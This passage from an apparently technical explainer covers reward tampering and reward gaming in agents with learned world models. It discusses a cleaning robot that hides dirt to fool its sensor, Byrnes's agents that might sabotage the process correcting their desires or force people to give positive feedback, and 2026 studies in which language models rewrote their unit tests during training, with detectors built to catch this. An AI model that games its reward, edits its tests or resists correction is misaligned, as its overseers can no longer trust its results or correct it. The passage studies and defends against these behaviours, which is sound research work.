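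The proposed remedy allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. If the agent loses with a working sensor, its expected utility is 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent keeps playing.

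In general, the restriction reduces the value of an allowed action to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum covers all states s and utility functions u. The reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it. The agent can still learn, because an actual reward may change its beliefs about u. The restriction only prevents it from choosing actions that will shift those beliefs in a direction it can predict.

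An agent could also avoid manipulating the reward by planning with its current beliefs about u and ignoring future learning. But its goal would then change with each new reward, giving it a reason to stop learning, much as the TI-considering robot had a reason to block its update. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this conflict by planning with the beliefs it will have after the next reward.

They tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten utility functions. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the highest reward. The restricted agent worked out C from B using two well-chosen states in which the sensor was known to work. Under most settings, the restriction then limited it to states with a working sensor.

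The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that B and C agree exactly whenever the sensor works, which is unlikely for learned networks. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method tolerates small differences. The restriction removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't rule out every faulty sensor. For example, in a neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because the expected reward is 0 anyway. The candidate utility functions take states as inputs, so a new ontology would require translating each of them.

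Everitt and colleagues later described another way to learn a reward function without letting the agent steer the learning. The agent uses the reward function that the user's corrections would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent may still have an incentive to learn more about that function, and the researchers warn that it might do so in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully questioning the user.

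### Desires that a reward signal keeps correcting

The agent discussed so far calculates the reward of every future it considers. Many agents can't do this, because they learn what is rewarded only by experiencing it. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) that such an agent pursues something other than the reward itself.

He divides the agent into two parts. One part plans, guided by desires, which he defines as whatever makes it prefer one plan or thought to another. These desires attach to concepts in the agent's world model. The other part, which he calls a "little demon", compares how much the agent desired something with the reward that followed, and adjusts the desires to reduce the difference. If the agent gave an outcome 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. It applies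 a simple learning rule and does not understand what the concepts mean. In technical terms, the desires are the agent's learned value function and reward model, and the demon is the algorithm that trains them.

The two parts together tend to increase reward, but the planning part acts on its own desires. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive to get reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong drive, in which the agent cares only about reward. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, because food, friendship and many other things also get credit when a reward arrives.

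Several details affect whether the agent comes to desire the reward signal. If credit goes mainly to events just before the reward, the signal comes too late to get much. Concepts that the agent learns early also have an advantage. Suppose it has learned that eating sweets brings a reward of 10, and later finds that a certain signal in its own circuits predicts the same reward. It already expects 10 and receives 10, so there is no error to correct and it doesn't come to desire the signal. A robot that knows all about its reward button may therefore not want to take it from its owner. Byrnes says only that it might or might not.

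The argument also depends on how the agent plans. A commenter on the post agreed that reinforcement-learning agents don't necessarily plan to maximise future reward, but pointed out that designers can build planning agents that do. A belief-based reward can produce such an agent. If the planner can apply the reward mapping to any predicted state, it can find a state that the mapping overrates before experiencing it. An agent like Byrnes's would first have to come across the error, or imagine a plan that its learned desires overrate.

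An agent that judges plans by its present desires also has little reason to deceive itself. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a person who loves the moon and learns that a villain plans to destroy it. The person wouldn't try to believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon. One reader replied that people deceive themselves like this all the time. The reply has some merit, because desires in Byrnes's sense can attach to thoughts as well as outcomes, and an agent that finds a comforting thought desirable may avoid evidence against it.

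Continual correction helps with a changing world model, since new rewards can attach desires to new concepts. But an agent that understands the process may want to protect its present desires. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the demon unless its training has also made it want the corrections to continue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he also warns that too much correction can make an agent's motivations fit the reward function too well, including its errors. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may learn to force people to give positive feedback.

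Byrnes also suggests confining the changes to one part of the system. Dozens of learned functions would each assess one property of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating a lot. A simple, readable formula would combine the assessments and could change with the circumstances, so that eating counts in a plan's favour when an animal is hungry and against it when the animal is full. For the cleaning robot, developers could retrain the dirt assessment whenever the encoder changed, without changing the formula. This would make LeCun's fixed cost more practical, but only if each assessment kept its meaning. Byrnes admits that he has no specific plan for choosing or training the assessments.

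### Freezing, retraining or translating

A designer whose world model is still learning has three main ways to keep the reward pointed at the same outcome.

Freezing the encoder keeps the numbers in the latent state from changing meaning, as long as the designer also freezes any memory that contributes to that state. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a frozen encoder. However, a frozen encoder can't learn new distinctions. If it doesn't register bleach on the floor, later experience won't teach it to. It may also do badly in a house with unfamiliar furniture or lighting.

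The designer can reduce this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the encoder for the reward and letting another keep learning for the agent's other decisions. The robot then has to run both encoders. To plan for the reward, it also has to predict the frozen encoder's future states, and those predictions may be wrong even when its predictions of the learning encoder's states are right.

Retraining the mapping lets the whole model improve. The designer should keep the original labelled recordings, not just their latent states, so that the new encoder can process them again and the old labels remain usable. Fitting a small mapping to the results takes little computation. However, the new mapping may treat unlabelled situations differently from the old one, even if both fit every label. New situations also need new labels, and for a cleaning robot, people have to look under rugs to provide them.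 The policy and critic may need more training too, because they learned from the old rewards.

DreamerV3 can keep retraining its reward predictor because the environment supplies the rewards. In a home, the designer would instead need a steady supply of labels from people who check the floor directly rather than through the robot's camera.

To translate, the designer keeps the old reward mapping and fits a function from new latent states to old ones. If both encoders can process the same recordings, each recording gives a matching pair of states without any labelling. This avoids most of de Blanc's search, which had to match the models by their behaviour alone. In the example with swapped entries, (0.1, 0.9) corresponds to (0.9, 0.1), and (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). These two pairs are enough, because the only linear map that fits both swaps the entries back.

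A translated state lacks whatever information the old state left out, and the translation may fail in situations that the paired recordings don't cover. Errors can also build up if each version is translated into the one before it. If each update preserves the correct reward in 99 percent of situations, and the errors are independent, only about 82 percent will still be correct after 20 updates. Translating each new version directly into the original states avoids this, but the designer has to keep the original encoder, and the translation may get harder as new models become less like the original.

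Translation is suitable when the model has only rearranged what it already represented, but if it has learned something new that matters for the reward, retraining is more suitable. The designer can look for signs of either kind of change by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and having people inspect the cases where the rewards differ. This would reveal the swapped entries immediately, but not the bleach if both versions failed to account for it, because they would give the same wrong reward.

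## Limiting the optimisation and testing for gaming

Some errors will probably remain in the world model and the reward mapping, however carefully a designer maintains them. The agent can exploit an error only if its search reaches it. A designer can therefore penalise plans that the model has little data on, keep the agent close to behaviour that people have already checked, and keep labelling the new situations it reaches. The penalties usually reduce the agent's reward somewhat, and someone still has to check what happens in the real world.

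### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Two groups proposed uncertainty penalties in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such agents can't correct their world model through new experience, so they are especially prone to model exploitation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model's prediction may be after action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent then trains inside the model as usual.

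If u never underestimates the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised total in the model can't exceed its true total. The proof starts from the gap between the policy's unpenalised total in the model and its true total. This gap is the discounted sum, over all steps, of the difference in true value between the next state in the model and the next state in reality. These values are unknown, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, none can exceed 1/(1 − γ). If u is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, each step adds at most γu/(1 − γ) to the gap. Setting λ to γ/(1 − γ) therefore subtracts at least as much as the model's errors could have added.

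This weight is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. With the larger weight, an uncertainty of 0.05 subtracts 4.95 from the reward, although the reward for a single step is at most 1. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *MOPO* (2020) mentions that the bound is loose. Yu and colleagues also estimate u from the variance that their learned models predict, which may be too low, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the practical version.

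Designers often estimate u by training several models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this captures uncertainty caused by a lack of data. It doesn't penalise randomness in the world. If every model predicts that sweeping works 80 percent of the time, the models agree, even though the result is uncertain.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It treats a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In the world model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the practical version marks a pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more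 than a threshold.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model has the starting states right, a policy's total reward in this pessimistic model exceeds its real total by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, that is 1.8 for an α of 0.01 and 0.18 for an α of 0.001. However, the model gives a good policy a low score if the policy has to pass through unknown states. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. MOReL achieved the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

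Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a standard method for training policies and applies it to real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined run when it enters an uncertain region, with a reward of 0 from then on. A designer who copies this should check that the agent can't gain by ending the run. If a robot loses reward for using energy at every step and rarely earns any, 0 may be the best result available. A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent plans to the safe horizon that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives.

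The guarantees concern only the world model. Yu and colleagues' proof uses the same reward function in the model and in reality, and Kidambi and colleagues assume that the designer knows the reward. If the reward mapping gives full reward to a house with dirt under the rug, an agent can hide the dirt there and both theorems can still hold.

### The penalty on the cleaning robot

The invented robot whose state records only visible dirt scored 0.60 for cleaning and 0.90 for hiding dirt, although the true value of hiding it was −0.05. Suppose the uncertainty is 0 for doing nothing, 0.05 for cleaning, and 0.10 for hiding, because the recordings contain fewer examples of hiding.

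| Penalty weight λ | Clean | Hide | Do nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | Hide |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | Hide |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | Clean |
| 15 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0 | Do nothing |

Cleaning is the best choice only for weights between 6 and 12. The designer can't find this range from the robot's own scores, which don't show that hiding is bad, so someone has to look under the rug.

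The penalty also works here for a reason that has little to do with the fault. The model correctly predicts that no dirt will be visible after the robot hides it, and hiding gets a larger penalty only because it is rarer in the recordings. If the designer adds more recordings of hiding and the model's uncertainty about it falls to 0.05, the scores become 0.60 − 0.05λ for cleaning and 0.90 − 0.05λ for hiding. Hiding then leads by 0.30 at every weight, so improving the model has removed the only thing that discouraged hiding. A weight above 18 merely makes the robot do nothing.

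A cutoff on uncertainty has the same weakness. A cutoff of 0.07 blocks hiding in the first case, but when both actions have an uncertainty of 0.05, any cutoff either allows both or blocks both.

### What agreement among models can't reveal

Suppose five world models all take the same latent state as input, and the encoder gives the same state to a clean house and a house with hidden dirt. Each model then makes the same prediction for both houses. The five may disagree with each other because they lack data, but their disagreement is also the same for both houses, so the designer can't use it to work out which house the robot is in.

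Giving each model its own encoder helps only if some encoders keep information that the others discard. If nobody lifts the rug in the recordings, all five may discard information about the dirt under it. Designers could make the models differ more usefully by training one of them to also predict the readings of an additional sensor, such as one that measures pressure under the rug.

An ensemble of reward mappings has a similar limit. If the people who labelled the recordings never looked under the rug, every mapping learns to ignore what is there. But the ensemble can reveal when more than one reward fits the labels. In the earlier example with two rooms, the designer cared only about the kitchen, but the kitchen and garage were equally clean in every recording. Three mappings that fit the labels equally well might have weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). For cleaning the kitchen they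 return 1, 0.5 and 0, and for cleaning the garage 0, 1.5 and 3.

Subtracting λ times the range of these scores from their average gives 0.5 − λ for the kitchen and 1.5 − 3λ for the garage. The kitchen scores higher only when λ is above 0.5, where both scores are negative. The penalty can therefore keep the robot out of the garage, but it can't get it to clean the kitchen. The disagreement is more useful as a guide to which label to collect next, in this case one for a clean kitchen with a dirty garage.

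### Staying near a reference policy

A designer may know that a reward works well for some existing behaviour, such as people cleaning their homes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this to limit the effect of errors in the reward itself. The method starts with a reference policy and the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the situations it visits. It then penalises a new policy for dividing its time among situations differently from the reference policy.

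The comparison uses the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the discounted visit count described earlier, expressed as a share of the policy's time. The distance between a policy π and the reference policy is

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

which is 0 if the two spend their time in the same way and very large if π often does something the reference policy rarely does. The agent maximises

J(π) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²

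where J(π) is the policy's average proxy reward and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

Suppose the people in the recordings cleaned a patch of dirt 90 percent of the time, did nothing 9 percent of the time and hid it 1 percent of the time. The correlation between the three actions' average scores and true values is then about 0.86, which gives a penalty weight of about 0.089. The distance √χ² is 0.33 for a robot that always cleans and 9.95 for one that always hides. The penalty therefore lowers the score for always cleaning from 0.60 to 0.57, and the score for always hiding from 0.90 to about 0.01. The best policy under this formula still hides dirt about 2 percent of the time, because people sometimes hid it too.

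The designer has to know r, which requires finding the true reward for a sample of the recordings. The sample may show that the method can't help. If people had hidden the dirt 20 percent of the time and cleaned it 71 percent of the time, the correlation would be slightly negative, and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. In the kitchen and garage example, the recordings give a perfect correlation, so the penalty weight is zero. But nobody in the recordings cleaned only the garage, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a robot that does. Even when the correlation is very high, a designer still has to rule out unfamiliar behaviour separately.

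Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five settings where optimising the proxy without a restraint led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. In one, a simulated robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). One column shows results with a penalty for differing from the reference policy in how often it chooses each action in a given state, and the next shows results with a penalty for differing in occupancy.

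| Setting | Reference policy | No restraint | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
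| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | – |

Occupancy matters in the insulin task because a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the reference policy in its actions, but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, the reference policy was poor, and the policy restrained to stay near it did much worse than one trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could find only by measuring the true outcome.

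With a belief-based reward, a comparison with normal behaviour can miss gaming if the designer leaves out the agent's actions. Suppose the comparison uses only latent states that record visible dirt. A robot that hides dirt then seems to behave normally, because hiding and cleaning lead to the same state. Including the actions would distinguish the two.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee weak in the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they train the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the robot example, always cleaning is truly worth about 0.061 more than copying the people. The older formula guarantees an improvement of about 0.026, and the newer one guarantees about 0.030. The new method consistently did better in the worst case across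 five test settings. It still requires an estimate of r, and its guarantee also excludes behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

### Collecting labels where the policy now goes

Labels collected under one policy are evidence that the reward works in the situations that policy reaches. Once the agent has learned to behave differently, the designer needs labels from its new behaviour. CORE applied the same idea by repeatedly refitting its video reward model.

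New labels can also reveal gaming with far fewer inspections. Suppose the robot hides dirt under the rug in one of every 1,000 old recordings. If people inspect 500 of them at random, they have a 61 percent chance of finding no cases. If the trained robot now hides dirt half the time, people who check its work ten times have only about a 0.1 percent chance of missing it.

After adding the labels, the designer refits the mapping and trains the policy again. The new policy may exploit a different error in the mapping, for example by pushing dirt under the sofa, so one round is rarely enough. The designer should keep the old labels in the training set, because the new mapping could otherwise get familiar situations wrong.

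### A test procedure

The tests below are in the order a designer would run them. The first is a measurement outside the agent's state, because the other tests need something trustworthy to compare with.

| Test | What gaming looks like | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label states that the optimised policy reaches, using an outside measurement | High reward where the measurement finds a failure | Failures that are rare or that the measurement can't detect |
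| Compare reward in imagination with reward in reality | Much higher reward in imagination | Errors that raise both rewards, and good plans that the model wrongly rejects |
| Follow the reward and the outside measurement during training | The reward rises while the measured outcome stalls or gets worse | Gaming that starts after the last check, or stops for a while |
| Search for high-scoring states and inspect them | Top-scoring states that people consider bad or can't interpret | States that a stronger search would find |
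| Repeat everything after each model update | A test that used to pass now fails | Changes between tests, and errors that every version shares |

For the cleaning robot, the outside measurement could be a person who lifts the rug, or a scale that weighs the dust bag. The scale would also reveal dirt left under the sofa, because that dirt would be missing from the bag too. Neither result should feed into the agent's observations or reward. Otherwise the agent may learn to influence the measurement, and the designer would need another one. People should mainly check states with high rewards, where gaming would appear. If they check 100 such states at random and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate among such states is below about 3 percent.

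The second test, the earlier check for wrong forecasts, would catch the robot that drives over dirt at full speed but not the one that hides dirt. Hiding scores 0.90 on average both in imagination and in reality, so only the outside measurement shows that failure.

A single check partway through training can mislead. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. The models could also rewrite the code that tested their solutions, although nobody prompted them to. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions usually still failed the rewritten versions. From about step 10 to step 25, they went back to solving the problems. After that they began replacing the tests with simple print statements, which soon became their dominant behaviour. The pattern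 appeared in all five repetitions with each model, so someone who checked only at step 20 could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Wu and Tang concluded that the models went back to gaming because they rarely earned reward honestly. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still went back to rewriting tests. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models returned to gaming sooner. A designer should therefore test a robot on jobs that are hard for it as well as on easy ones.

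To search for high-scoring states, the designer can adjust the latent state directly in whatever direction raises the reward. This often produces states that no real house could cause, which reveal weak points in the mapping but may never matter. Searching over action sequences in the world model is more relevant because it finds plans the agent might use. If the agent has a decoder, people can look at pictures of the predicted results. But a state that omits hidden dirt will produce a picture of a clean house, so the designer should also carry out the best-scoring plans in a test room and inspect the result.

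Every failure should go into a permanent collection of test cases, along with its original recordings. The designer also has to retrain the policy and test its new behaviour. A new version may pass all the old cases because developers corrected those errors, but still game the reward in a way the collection doesn't cover.

### Signs of gaming inside language models

Several studies from 2026 look for gaming inside the network as well as in its results. Wu and Tang looked for a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming, in which only one sentence of each pair described exploiting a measure. They took the average difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs as the direction, and it correctly separated the sentences in the other 20 pairs. During training, an attempt's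 score along this direction distinguished attempts that rewrote the tests from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

They then used the score to reduce the reward. If an attempt's shortcut score was z standard deviations above the average for its group, they multiplied its reward by

1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

with α = 2. This factor is negative for every z above 0, so an attempt that would have earned the full 3.5 points counts against the behaviour that produced it. The table shows how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they could, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't.

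| Method | Phi-4-mini: rewrote tests | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: rewrote tests | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from another language model's judgement | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

An ordinary judge that read the models' answers did nearly as well at reducing gaming. Wu and Tang say that preventing a model from editing its tests would be simpler, and that they allowed editing only to make gaming easy to study. They leave larger models and other kinds of manipulation to future work. They found that the direction hardly changed during training, but they checked this only in ordinary training and in training where gaming went unpunished. A model trained against the direction might learn to game its reward without getting a high shortcut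 score.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoid this risk by not training the model against their detector. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. From 103 transcripts, 42 of them with a successful cheat, they found a direction v that separates passages where the model decides to cheat from passages where it declines. While the model reasons, they change its activations h only if the reading p along v exceeds a threshold τ:

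h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

With this cap, the model cheated on 3 percent or fewer of the impossible tasks, down from 27 percent, and still solved ordinary tasks about as well as before. A different method, which trained a direction to make honest replies more likely and added it at every step, reduced cheating to 0 percent. With that method, the model solved 82 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 75 percent. Written instructions against cheating reduced it to 2 percent on their own, but Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose their effect in very long tasks. They acknowledge that they tested one model mainly in one setting, had few examples, and relied on another language model for labels.

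In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) detect gaming from the gradient, a list with one number for each adjustable weight that describes how the network would have to change to make an answer more likely. They calculate the gradient for a small set of added weights in five layers and compress it into a short vector, the "fingerprint". An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the gaming.

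They tried this on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer or a hint, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could guess. To check whether a model had relied on a leaked hint, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and saw whether the model still answered correctly. Fingerprints had an F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the gaming and raises few false alarms, of around 80 percent on the logic and programming tasks. A rival method that cuts the model's reasoning short scored about 60 percent on both, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on programming. Neither rival had labelled examples, so the comparison slightly favours fingerprints.

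Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to select honest answers for further training. On the mathematics problems, this raised the share that a partly trained model solved honestly from 30.5 to 37.1 percent, compared with 32.0 percent when it was trained on a random selection of its correct answers. Training without any intervention had reduced honest solutions to 5.7 percent. The method recovered only part of the loss, since training without leaked answers reached 48.4 percent. Detection got worse once gaming accounted for more than 90 percent of answers, because the algorithm tends to divide the fingerprints into groups of similar size.

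### How far this carries over to agents with world models

None of these three studies tested an agent that plans with a learned world model. Wu and Tang's method may be the hardest to transfer. A language model is trained on a lot of text about people who cheat and take shortcuts, so sentences about office targets can reveal a direction that also applies to programming. There is no obvious reason why a robot's world model trained on video and touch would represent shortcuts as such. Its designer would need recordings of the robot gaming its reward, and the resulting detector would probably catch only those particular tricks.

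Fingerprints need less prior knowledge. A designer could calculate which change to the policy would make each sequence of actions more likely, group the sequences by these changes, and have people inspect a few from each group. Cleaning and hiding involve different movements, so they might form separate groups even if the latent state afterwards is identical. But the inspectors would still have to lift the rug to find out which group contained the hiding, and the groups could instead reflect harmless differences, such as the size of the room.

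Like the reward mapping, a detector that reads the latent state can't find dirt if the encoder has discarded the information about it. The language models, by contrast, had rewritten the tests or read the leaked answers themselves, so information about the gaming was available to them.

It would be safer to apply a correction like Meek and colleagues' cap to the activations of the policy network, which selects the actions, than to the robot's latent state. If the robot computes its reward from its latent state, changing that state changes both its predictions and its reward. A cap that lowered the entry for hidden dirt would make the robot treat a dirty house as clean.

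If a detector's output becomes part of the reward, the detector is another mapping that the agent can game. The designer could use one detector in training and keep another, built from different labels, only for testing. If the first detector stops detecting gaming while the second or the outside measurement still detects it, the agent has probably learned to evade the first.
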